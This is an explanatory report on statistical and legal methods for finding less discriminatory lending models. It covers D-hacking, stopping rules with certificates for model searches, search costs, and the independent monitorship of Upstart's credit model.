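No lender would use this rule, but a court might well use those two tests. The court would need repayment records to measure accuracy, and reliable ones usually predate the model because loans can take years to repay. It could measure disparity on recent applicants, since that requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. Such rules are also hard to exclude without excluding ordinary models. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts that each applicant will do what the most similar person on file did,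 is perfectly accurate on its own training data, and a large enough neural network can be too.

### Projected performance

Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA by its projected performance. A candidate qualifies if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the baseline and have significantly lower disparity. Whether a projection is reasonable is partly a legal question.

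Developers normally estimate a model's future performance by testing it on records they held back during training. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such records, because the plaintiff may have seen all the data while building the alternative. They suggest two rules of thumb. If both models are of the same type, such as two decision trees of the same depth, the one that does better on representative data will probably do better in future. If the plaintiff's model is much more complex than the lender's, the court should ask whether it has merely memorised the data.

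The second rule is weaker, since some very large models predict new cases well. Once the plaintiff has submitted a model, a court could instead check disparity by running the model on later applicants and comparing the selection rates. A similar check on accuracy would take years.

### Why the fairest-looking model is partly lucky

Even when the models have not memorised the data, a developer will usually overestimate how much searching among them reduces disparity. Any measurement of disparity contains some chance error, and the model with the lowest measured disparity is likely to be one whose error made its disparity look smaller than it is.

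Suppose a lender retrains its model 100 times, and every version would have the same disparity over a huge number of applicants. Any two versions disagree on a random 10% of applicants. If the lender tests them on 500 men and 500 women, the measured disparities vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The lowest of 100 such measurements is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the version with the lowest measured disparity appears to reduce disparity by 3.5 points but gives no reduction on new applicants.

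In practice some versions really are less discriminatory than others. The lower half of the table assumes that the true disparities also have a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

| True disparities | People tested | Apparent reduction | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 500 men, 500 women | 3.5 points | 0 points |
| All equal | 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 1.1 points | 0 points |
| Varied | 500 men, 500 women | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
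| Varied | 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 3.7 points | 3.4 points |

With more test data, the apparent reduction shrinks but the real one grows, because chance has less influence on which model the lender chooses. A lender can estimate the real reduction by measuring the chosen model again on people whose data weren't used to choose it.

### D-hacking

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call the problem discrimination-hacking, or D-hacking. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses data in many ways and reports only the statistically significant result. A developer can D-hack by accident, by searching many models and trusting the best score. A company can also do it deliberately, to appear compliant without paying for a thorough search.

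The experiment used a standard fairness toolkit to train four types of model to equalise selection rates between men and women. It used two datasets, mortgage applications from the Boston area and German Credit, and split each randomly into training and test data ten times. The table compares each model's average disparity across the splits with its disparity on the single split that made logistic regression look best.

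| Model | Boston, average | Boston, chosen division | German Credit, average | German Credit, chosen division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points | 8.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points | 8.1 points | 5.0 points |

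On the Boston data, logistic regression had about twice the average disparity of the other models, yet a developer who reported results only for the chosen division could present it as the fairest. The German Credit result is less striking because the four models' averages are within about a point of each other, so none was clearly the worst. Logistic regression was also only 69.5% accurate on the chosen German Credit division, about as accurate as approving everyone.

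Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers measure fairness as carefully as accuracy, by averaging results over several splits of the data and reporting confidence intervals. They also suggest that companies record every analysis they run and commit to a testing plan in advance. A regulator could go further and test models on a population the developer has never seen, though it would have to change that population regularly to stop developers from tailoring their models to it.

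### Choosing the fairest of 100 retrained models

In their retraining experiment, Laufer and colleagues measured how much of a reduction remains when the chosen model is tested on data that weren't used to choose it. They split each dataset into training data, evaluation data for choosing a model, and test data. For each method, they trained 10,000 models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They simulated a search by drawing up to 100 of these models, choosing the fairest on the evaluation data, and measuring its fairness on the test data. They repeated the search 2,000 times for each number of models drawn.

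The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 models in its search. Utility is again the true positive rate minus the weighted false positive rate, so an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to selecting another 1% of the people who merit selection. An asterisk marks a change that had the same direction in at least 95% of the repetitions.

| Dataset and model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was also fairest on test data |
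|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Data | −4.5 points* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | Data | −1.7 points* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | Seed | −0.6 points* | +0.013* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest | Data | −1.0 points* | +0.012* | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | Data | −0.2 points | −0.001 | 1.1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | Data | −1.4 points | −0.006 | 1.8% |
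| German Credit, random forest | Seed | +0.2 points | −0.003 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | Data | −0.6 points | +0.003 | 1.3% |

On the Adult dataset, every method reduced disparity among people whose data was not used to train or choose the model. The random forests also gained utility, but their disparity fell by a point or less. Logistic regression lost utility, so a lender that tolerates little loss might not accept the chosen model as an LDA. The search selected for low disparity alone, so a developer could avoid some of that loss by first discarding the models with low utility.

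On German Credit, a developer who picked one of the 100 models at random would get the one that was fairest on test data about 1% of the time. The searches did about as well, so the evaluation data was almost no help in finding that model.

The asterisks are also weaker evidence than they look, because each repetition drew a new set of models but used the same people in the evaluation and test data. The variation across repetitions therefore reflects which models a developer happens to train, but not which applicants happen to be in the data.

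### Rejected models that later prove fairer

In searches on the Adult dataset, the random forest the developer chose had the least disparity on test data of those trained only 30% to 37% of the time. Developers who tried more models picked the fairest one less often, even though the average disparity of the chosen model was lower.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to follow some legal scholars' suggestion of punishing companies for having considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Their argument is convincing when the company chose on the best evidence it had, because anyone who later picks out the rejected model with the lowest disparity on new data is partly selecting for luck. It is less convincing when the company rejected a model despite its lower disparity on the evaluation data. A record of the search would help a court tell the two cases apart.

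A plaintiff can take advantage of the same luck. Suppose a lender has two models that look identical on all its data, and it uses the first. A year later, the applicants' records suggest that the second would have had less disparity. Laufer and colleagues argue that this is a poor basis for finding the lender at fault, because the lender could not have known. But the second model is now more likely than not to be fairer for future applicants, which is a reason to switch. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve the conflict between judging the lender on what it knew and improving its future decisions.

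### When the applicants change

The test data in the retraining experiment came from the same population as the training data. But a lender may train a model on customers in one region and use it in another, or keep using it while the economy changes. The mix of groups, the default rate, applicants' incomes, or the link between income and repayment may then shift.

Black, Gillis and Hall trained their four models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region. They also trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee.

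| Model | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 points | 12.1 points | 7.8 points | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 points | 30.6 points | 3.5 points | 9.7 points |
| Random forest | 1.0 points | 5.9 points | 8.8 points | 12.7 points |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 3.3 points | 11.5 points |

Disparity rose in all eight cases, and in both datasets the model that looked fairest at first was not the fairest after the move. In the mortgage data, all four models became more accurate in the new area, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the rise in disparity.

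Some of the rise in the mortgage data may be due to chance. The accuracies in Suffolk County are all multiples of 1/127, which suggests a test set of 127 applications or a small multiple of that. With so few applications, a measured disparity can easily be off by several points. The experiment is good evidence that equal selection rates in one place may not carry over to another, but weak evidence of how large the change will be.

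### How much data does a lender need?

The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy. A lender with limited data that tries to build a model on this frontier will usually fall short of it. *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) describes this as a three-way trade-off between fairness, accuracy and sample size, because the upper bound it proves on accuracy loss is higher with a finite sample than with full knowledge of the population.

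*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) studies this extra loss when disparity is measured as the difference in selection rates. It derives a lower bound on any method's worst-case loss and proposes a method whose loss shrinks as fast as that bound allows. The method controls disparity across the whole population only as the amount of data grows, so it cannot guarantee a small lender an exact reduction.

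In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how the effects of limited data differ between two groups. They measure fairness by the gap in the groups' prediction errors, not their selection rates, and assume that one linear model is used for both groups. They find that estimation error can make predictions worse for one group and better for the other, even when the overall loss is small. A developer may therefore not get the balance between the groups that they aimed for.

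Fallah and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between the intended and actual results. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data from both groups. If the groups are similar, a lender should collect more data on the group that matters more to its objective or has more varied characteristics. If the features that predict default differ sharply between groups, and the lender cannot learn applicants' characteristics from another source, they recommend collecting repayment data on similar numbers of borrowers from each group.

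The precision of a measured disparity in selection rates depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. If a model approves about half of each group and a lender tests it on 900 men and 100 women, the measured disparity has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Testing another 100 men lowers this only to 5.2 points, but testing another 100 women instead lowers it to 3.9.

### Testing whether a better model exists

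Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, offer a statistical test of whether an existing model can become fairer without losing accuracy. It starts from the hypothesis that no such improvement is possible, and has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random, for example in half.
2. Use one part to find a promising alternative, by any search method.
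3. Use the other part to test whether the alternative is more accurate for each of the two groups and has less disparity. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
4. Repeat the process with new random divisions, and take the median p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if there were no real improvement.) To keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, the median must be below 2.5%.

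Repeating the test on different divisions of the data guards against D-hacking by the person running it. A plaintiff who secretly tried 14 independent divisions at the 5% level and reported the best would have about a 51% chance of finding an improvement that does not exist. Divisions of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but the plaintiff would still have an incentive to try several. The median is harder to manipulate because at least half of the divisions must give a favourable result. Auerbach and colleagues prove that this advantage holds if the number of divisions is large enough. Seven would suffice at the 5% level if the results were independent.

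An analyst can also test for an improvement of a given size, such as a 20% reduction in disparity, or allow a small loss of accuracy. Setting a size lets the analyst check for the meaningful reduction that the definition of an LDA requires. The accuracy condition is stricter than usual, because a model fails if it is less accurate for one group, even if it is more accurate overall.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to choose patients for a special care programme. The hospital automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. They rejected the hypothesis that the algorithm could not be improved, even when they considered only linear models as alternatives. They found that large gains in fairness were possible without loss of accuracy, but could not establish that accuracy could be greatly improved without making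 the algorithm less fair.

A failed test does not prove that no LDA exists. The search in the second step may have missed a better model, or the sample may have been too small to confirm one. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) estimates the frontier itself and a given model's distance from the frontier's fairest point, so it does not rely on a particular search. Both methods need the true outcome for everyone in the sample, which lenders do not have.

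### When the lender never sees the outcome

A lender doesn't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. This affects measurements of accuracy but not of disparity, because the lender can count how many men and women a model would approve without knowing who would repay.

Suppose a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. An alternative model would reject 50 of those borrowers and approve 50 people the lender turned down. Of the 50 borrowers it would reject, 30 repaid and 20 defaulted, so the alternative makes 10 more errors on them than the baseline. It makes up the difference only if at least 30 of the 50 newly approved people would have repaid, and the lender has no repayment records for those people.

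*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the test for an LDA to this situation. The main version of the test assumes that two applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay, whether or not they received a loan. Borrowers can then stand in for similar applicants who were rejected. If a quarter of applicants with certain features received loans, each of those borrowers is weighted to count as four applicants. The method uses machine learning to estimate these weights, corrects for errors in the estimates, and tests the hypothesis that no LDA exists.

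The assumption fails if loan officers relied on information that the lender did not record, such as impressions from an interview. Rejected applicants might then be more likely to default than borrowers with the same recorded data, and the test could identify an LDA that would lose the lender money.

For this case, Liu and colleagues derive a worst-case criterion, which assumes that the baseline's decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing. In the example, this means that none of the 50 newly approved people would repay, and the alternative would make 60 more errors than the baseline. If another model still improves accuracy for both groups without increasing disparity, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are. Only a strong alternative can meet this criterion, and so far the criterion applies only to a known population. The October 2026 draft has no finished procedure for applying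 it to a sample, and does not apply either version to real data.

Liu and colleagues also use a broader definition of an LDA. A model counts if it is at least as accurate as the lender's for both groups, has no more disparity, and is strictly better on at least one of these measures. A lender's model could therefore fail the test just because a more accurate model with the same disparity exists. Extra accuracy usually leaves some room to reduce disparity, but the test does not measure how much.

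Both versions also need some repayment records for every kind of applicant. A lender that strictly applies a cut-off has none for the people below it, and reweighting cannot replace them. The lender could obtain these records by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, though this would lead to more defaults.

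## When can a developer stop searching, and what does the search cost?

Because a developer can always train another model, they need a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which Chris Hays, Ben Laufer, Solon Barocas and Manish Raghavan posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, treats this as an optimal stopping problem. The developer repeatedly runs a fixed training procedure with some randomness, such as in which records each model learns from. They discard models that are not accurate enough, keep the acceptable one with the least disparity, and stop when the expected gain from another model is worth less than that model costs. They do not need to compute the lowest possible disparity, which can be very hard.

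### Comparing the next model's gain with its cost

The stopping threshold is

γ = *c* / *b*,

where *c* is the cost of producing one more acceptable model and *b* is the value of reducing disparity by one percentage point. If a model costs $100 and the developer values each point at $1,000, γ (gamma) is 0.1 points. The developer should train another model only if they expect it to lower the best disparity so far by more than 0.1 points. If only one trained model in five is accurate enough, *c* has to cover five training runs.

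Most new models bring no improvement, which lowers the expected gain. For example, a 5% chance of a 2-point improvement is an expected gain of 0.1 points.

A developer who knew how much disparity varied among retrained models could calculate exactly when to stop. Suppose the disparities are spread evenly between 5 and 15 points. With a γ of 0.1, the developer should stop at the first model below about 6.4 points, which takes seven models on average. Real developers do not know this distribution, and after an unlucky run of models, much better ones could remain unfound. They can only calculate an upper bound on the expected gain and accept a small probability δ (delta) that the bound is wrong.

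### A bound on the expected gain

Hays and colleagues split the expected gain into two factors:

expected gain = chance that the next model is better × average improvement if it is.

Disparity cannot fall below zero, so the improvement can be no larger than the best disparity so far. For the chance of an improvement after *t* models, where *t* is at least 2, the upper bound is

*p̄*(*t*) = 1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)).

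The formula comes from a betting argument. If all the models the procedure could produce are ranked by disparity, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the chance that the next model has lower disparity than the best one so far equals that best model's rank. A rank of 0.02 means a 2% chance of improvement.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each new model, that its rank will be above some value θ. At fair odds, each win multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − θ), and one loss wipes it out. If the gambler spreads the dollar evenly over all values of θ, the total after *t* models depends only on *t* and the best rank so far. The total becomes large only if the best rank is still high after many models, which means the developer has been unlucky. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The rank at which the total would reach $20 is therefore an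 upper bound on the best rank that holds at every step with 95% probability.

The table uses a δ of 5% and assumes that the best disparity so far is 10 points.

| Models trained | Highest chance that the next is better | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 61 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 300 | 2.9% | 0.29 points |
| 985 | 1.0% | just under 0.1 points |

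These bounds are conservative. The 62nd model has, on average, a 1 in 62 chance (1.6%) of beating the best of the first 61, well below the bound of 11%. A developer who had committed in advance to checking only once, after 61 models, could use a bound of 4.8%. The bound in the table is higher because it must hold after every model, so that the developer can look at each result and stop at any time. Hays and colleagues also derive a more complicated bound that shrinks faster in very long searches, and show that it can hardly be improved.

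The bound on the size of the improvement is also conservative, because it allows for the next improvement to remove all the disparity. If better models are at least as rare as worse ones at the low end of the range, the average improvement is at most half the lowest disparity found so far, and the developer in the example needs about 450 models instead of 985. If no model the procedure can produce has a disparity below 8 points, the improvement is at most 2 points and about 160 models are enough. But the developer has to justify each of these assumptions separately.

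### The stopping rule and its certificate

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the training procedure and choose δ and γ.
2. Train an acceptable model and measure its disparity.
3. Multiply the lowest disparity so far by *p̄*(*t*).
4. If the result is below γ, stop and keep the model with the lowest disparity. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The procedure always stops. With a δ of 5% and a γ of 0.1 points, it takes at most about 12,400 models, even if the best disparity stays at 100 points. The developer can wait to set γ and decide what a reduction is worth as results come in, because the bound holds at every step.

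When the search stops, the developer has a certificate that, with at least 95% probability, the expected gain from one more model is at most γ. They can show this to a court or to their compliance team. Black and colleagues want companies to document why they ended a search, and the certificate provides a numerical reason.

The certificate guarantees only that the reduction the developer can expect from 100 more models is worth no more than the $10,000 they would cost. A less discriminatory model may still exist, because a bound of 0.1 points per model allows those 100 models to remove as much as 10 points in total.

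Obtaining the certificate can also cost more than the remaining disparity seems to justify. In the example, 985 models cost $98,500, but removing the last 10 points would be worth only $10,000 to the developer. The same is true whenever the developer makes no assumptions about the size of the improvement, because the bound falls slowly. A developer who cared only about value for money would stop much sooner. The certificate is most worthwhile when extra models are very cheap or when the evidence itself is valuable.

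### Experiments on Adult, Folktables and HMDA

Hays and colleagues tested the procedure on Adult and two other public datasets. One was census data from the Folktables collection, which the models used to predict whether people in Alabama had a job. The other was mortgage records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which the models used to predict whether applications in New York in 2017 led to a loan. Disparity was the gap between white people and everyone else.

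To compare the bound with the truth, the researchers treated each full dataset as the whole population. They drew 3,000 records as the developer's data, trained 5,000 models on random parts of those records, and measured each model's true disparity on the full dataset. They did this 45 times for each dataset and type of model.

| Dataset and model | Average accuracy | Average disparity | Standard deviation of disparity | Searches in which the bound failed |
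|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.4% | 9.8 points | 1.0 points | 0.6% |
| Adult, random forest | 81.8% | 6.0 points | 1.3 points | 7.7% |
| Adult, gradient boosting | 82.1% | 10.9 points | 1.3 points | 0.6% |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 78.0% | 7.3 points | 1.5 points | 16.1% |
| Folktables, random forest | 81.0% | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | 38.1% |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 80.8% | 6.3 points | 1.3 points | 19.6% |
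| HMDA, logistic regression | 73.4% | 30.0 points | 2.1 points | 0% |
| HMDA, random forest | 74.8% | 19.2 points | 5.2 points | 0% |
| HMDA, gradient boosting | 78.0% | 19.4 points | 1.3 points | 0% |

The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20 points apart, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5 points, so a developer could usually choose the model with the least disparity and lose little accuracy. The main exception was the random forest on HMDA, where the fairest model was about 5 points less accurate.

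The 20-point range overstates what one developer can expect, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest disparities among 225,000 models. If disparities follow a bell curve, the lowest disparity among 60 models is typically about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. That is a reduction of 2 to 5 points in most rows of the table and about 12 points for the random forest on HMDA. The real reduction would be smaller, because developers have to choose using imperfect measurements.

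After about 60 models, the expected gain from training another was only hundredths of a point for every dataset and type of model. In several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. The stopping rule generally required tens more models than necessary, and it did worse with logistic regression and on HMDA. The number of extra models depends heavily on γ. With a best disparity of 10 points and a γ of 0.1, the rule requires 985 models, although the gains in these experiments had fallen below 0.1 points after about 60.

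Hays and colleagues tried to reduce this excess by using the models themselves to estimate the typical size of an improvement. With a δ of 5%, this version sets aside the first 74 models to choose a benchmark and has to divide the 5% among three estimates. Its bounds were slightly worse than the simple ones. They also repeated the experiments with Fairlearn, a toolkit that limits disparity during training. The results were similar with a limit of 20 points, but retraining brought smaller further improvements with a limit of 5 points, so a developer who already trains for fairness should expect to stop earlier.

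### When the 95% guarantee failed

When the researchers gave the procedure each model's true disparity, the bound failed fewer than ten times across all simulated searches. When they measured disparity on limited test data, the bound failed in up to 38% of searches, and in up to 48% with Fairlearn, against a target of 5%. A search counts as failed here if the bound failed at any point in the first 100 models, so a certificate issued at one particular point would be wrong less often.

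Luck usually makes the chosen model's measured disparity lower than its true disparity. To extend the guarantee to limited data, Hays and colleagues assume that this gap does not, on average, shrink as the search finds models with lower measured disparity. The expected true improvement is then no larger than the expected measured improvement, so an upper bound on the measured improvement also applies to the true one. They attribute the assumption's failures in their simulations to drawing models from a fixed pool, and they expect it to hold in practice.

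There is reason to be less confident because the paper prints the assumption with its inequality reversed. In that form, the difference shrinks and the proof does not work. The researchers describe their check of the assumption with the same reversed formula, and cite as support that most of the plotted values are above zero. If the plots follow the printed formula, those values are evidence against the assumption the proof needs.

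The failures were also most common where the average disparity was low. The bound is proportional to the best measured disparity, so one measurement that happens to fall near zero makes the bound nearly zero too, even if the model's true disparity is several points. This probably explains some of the failures. A developer with a small test set and a modest disparity should not rely on the stated 95%.

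### The cost of computing

Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models, which took almost 138 days of processor time, or a little over three days on many processors at once. At a rental price of about 5 cents per processor-hour, they estimate the total cost at $165, or $0.00004 per model. At that cost per model, the 985 models in the worked example would cost 4 cents.

A lender should not expect the same figures, because these models were trained on fewer than 3,000 records, while credit developers often have hundreds of thousands or millions, with up to thousands of features. With more data, retrained models probably differ less from one another, so each new one brings a smaller gain. Each also takes longer to train, which raises γ. Both effects are reasons to stop sooner. Hays and colleagues add that they could not have trained enough models to repeat their analysis on much larger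 datasets.

Computing may still be a small part of a typical lender's costs. Even if each model needed 10,000 times as much computing as in the experiments, 985 models would cost about $400, at 40 cents each. Black and colleagues also expect modest computing costs for the fairly simple models common in lending, hiring and housing.

Training even one large neural network can be expensive. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers, as well as plaintiffs, could use their method of extrapolating from small models to judge whether a less discriminatory model is likely to exist. Given the method's weaknesses, a developer could use it to decide whether a full search is worthwhile, but not to replace one.

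The certificate also covers only the training procedure the developer fixed beforehand. That procedure may pick model types or settings at random, but it cannot use earlier results to choose what to try next, the way many tuning programs do. If a developer only retrains random forests, the certificate does not cover neural networks, new data or a different prediction target. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, argues that developers should also compare different model families.

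A developer can still use the certificate to decide when to stop retraining and move on to other interventions. Hays and colleagues suggest that a regulator might criticise a company that trained a million models when a hundred would have achieved nearly the same result, because it could have put that effort into another part of the search.

### Costs other than computing

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Their interview materials list five kinds of cost. The last column of the table adds the lender's decisions that each cost should affect.

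| Cost | What it covers | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Infrastructure and people | Whether to search |
| Search | Training runs | When to stop |
| Human | Staff time for searching and for deciding whether to change models | When to stop and whether to switch |
| Deployment | Installing and running the new model, retraining staff | Whether to switch |
| Performance | Changes in accuracy | Whether to switch |

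Only costs that rise with each additional model belong in *c*. A lender that has spent $200,000 setting up a search should ignore that sum when deciding whether to train a 62nd model.

**Staff and delay.** Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for disparity, so that the builders never see applicants' race or sex. One engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that builders would be told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis. This led to a slow back-and-forth between the teams. Another participant said that the arrangement requires two complete modelling teams. For these lenders, each new round of models requires a handover between teams as well as computing time.

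**Limits on testing.** One institution gives its builders an automated disparity check but limits how often they can run it. A lawyer there said that someone who ran it 150 times could infer demographic information from the results. After 150 models, the bound in the 10-point example is still about 0.5 points. A lender that allowed fewer runs would have to stop with a weaker certificate, even if computing were cheap.

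An engineer at another firm said the firm spends a set amount on a set number of alternative models. That number can be too low. Black and colleagues' 2024 article cites FairPlay, a company that tests lending models, which found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300. This could easily happen by chance. If one model in 200 were suitable and each search were independent, 100 searches would find nothing 61% of the time, while 300 would find at least one suitable model 78% of the time. The article concludes that the main bottleneck will probably be the cost of searching, rather than what a search can uncover.

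Some changes to the data are cheap. Companies often train on a small sample of the records they already hold, so adding more of those records costs little, and they can often construct a new prediction target from existing data. New features are more expensive because a lender, for example, needs them for every future application. If a bank-account report costs $1 and 100,000 people apply each year, using it costs the lender $100,000 a year, though the lender may recover some or all of this through more accurate decisions.

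Training data for a new feature can also take a long time to assemble. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* combined credit bureau records with bank-account data from a second company and compared its predictions with repayment on accounts opened in 2018–19. A lender that started collecting such data today would have to wait for enough of its loans to be repaid or default.

US lenders must give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau emphasised in 2022 that lenders must check the accuracy of the methods they use to produce those reasons. FinRegLab tested several such methods and found that some reliably identified the features that mattered to a model's predictions, while others did not. The differences tended to be largest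 for complex models. A lender that switches to a more complex alternative therefore has to validate the model's explanations as well as its accuracy and disparity.

Many of these costs recur. Black and colleagues expect companies to search again whenever they retrain their model or notice a change in its disparity.

### What stopping reveals about a developer's priorities

A developer's search is also evidence of how much they value reducing disparity. If they train another model, they presumably expect the reduction to be worth the cost, and the bound limits how large a reduction they could have expected.

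Suppose each model costs $100, the best disparity is 10 points, and the developer stops after 61 models. When they decided to train the 61st, the expected gain was at most about 1.13 points, with 95% probability, so they must have valued each point at about $88 or more. A developer who went on to train a 985th model must have valued each point at about $1,000 or more.

This reasoning gives only a minimum for the value the developer places on a point. A developer who stopped after 61 models might value a point at $10,000 but believe, perhaps correctly, that the next model would gain only 0.005 points. If the developer followed the stopping rule, however, an outsider can work out the value almost exactly. It must be just under $90 per point, because a higher value would have lowered γ and the search would have continued.

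The calculation depends on an accurate figure for the cost of each model. If each of the 61 models cost $0.00004, as in the experiments, a developer who followed the rule would have valued a one-point reduction at less than a hundredth of a cent. To defend stopping that early, a developer would have to show that each additional model had other substantial costs, such as staff time.

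## What have lenders' own searches achieved?

Few lenders publish their searches for less discriminatory models. Upstart, an online platform for loans funded by banks and investors, is an exception because it let an independent monitor test its model and report the results. The model uses applicants' education and other unconventional data alongside their credit records.

In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that lenders' use of education data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions. The lender Upstart disputed this. That December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund for the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor its lending. Under the agreement, the firm was to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

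Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges serving mainly one minority group ranked no lower on average than others. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its reports do not show how much these changes reduced disparity.

### The disparity at Upstart

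Upstart's model predicts how likely a borrower is to default and how likely they are to repay early, which reduces the interest investors earn. Upstart converts these predictions into an interest rate. It rejects applicants whose rate would exceed the maximum set by every bank willing to consider them.

The monitor estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. It measured disparity with an approval ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 90%. The monitor searched for alternatives whenever a group's ratio was below 90% and the gap was statistically significant.

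In the first quarter of 2021, only Black applicants had an approval-rate ratio below the 90% threshold, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 90%. Upstart called the disparity for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

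The public reports leave out the exact ratios and approval rates to protect Upstart's commercial information, so outsiders cannot work out the disparity in percentage points. A ratio of 90% means a gap of 2 points if the lender approves 20% of white applicants, but 8 points if it approves 80%.

### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

The monitor built a copy of Upstart's model and used an optimisation algorithm to try dropping many different combinations of its features. The monitor also tuned the hyperparameters, then retrained each version and measured its disparity and performance. Unlike a search that drops one feature at a time, this method can find features that cause little disparity individually but more in combination.

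The monitor ruled out any alternative that pushed another group's ratio below 90%, or that significantly worsened a ratio already below that level. It also meant to reject models that predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, but did not complete this check.

The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), compares two of the resulting models with the baseline. It measures performance with Upstart's own error score, which is higher when predictions are less accurate. The score's formula and usual level are confidential.

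| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 90% |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Investors' expected annual return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |

Both models significantly improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. The monitor credits only Model 4 with bringing every group to at least 90%, which implies that Black applicants' ratio stayed below 90% under Model 2. The monitor preferred Model 2 because Model 4 lost too much accuracy.

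The profit estimates probably make the alternatives look worse than they are. They are calculated as if the baseline's predictions were exactly right, so a borrower counts as underpriced whenever an alternative offers a lower rate than the baseline does. The monitor checked borrowers from 2017 and early 2018 and found that the baseline and both alternatives predicted too many defaults. Some applicants whom the baseline rejected or charged more might therefore have been profitable customers.

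Lending to more people can also harm those who default. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did, despite performing worse overall. Model 4 missed slightly more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

### Why Upstart and the monitor disagreed

The monitor concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative. Upstart had already updated its model by the time the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to later versions. Upstart rejected the monitor's standard for equal performance. The two sides were still at an impasse in the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

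Upstart tests a model on several portions of its data, and the error score varies across them. The monitor calculated from five portions that the average score had a standard error of 10 points, and proposed accepting any alternative model whose average was no more than 10 points worse. It reasoned that Upstart accepts this much uncertainty whenever it deploys a model, so a court might well find that an alternative within that range serves the business equally well.

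Upstart instead compares two models on the same portions and tests whether one is consistently better. Suppose the baseline's error scores on five portions are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's score is 5 points worse on each. That difference is smaller than the standard error of the baseline's average, which is about 7 points, so the monitor would treat the models as equally good. Upstart would reject the alternative because it did worse on all five portions.

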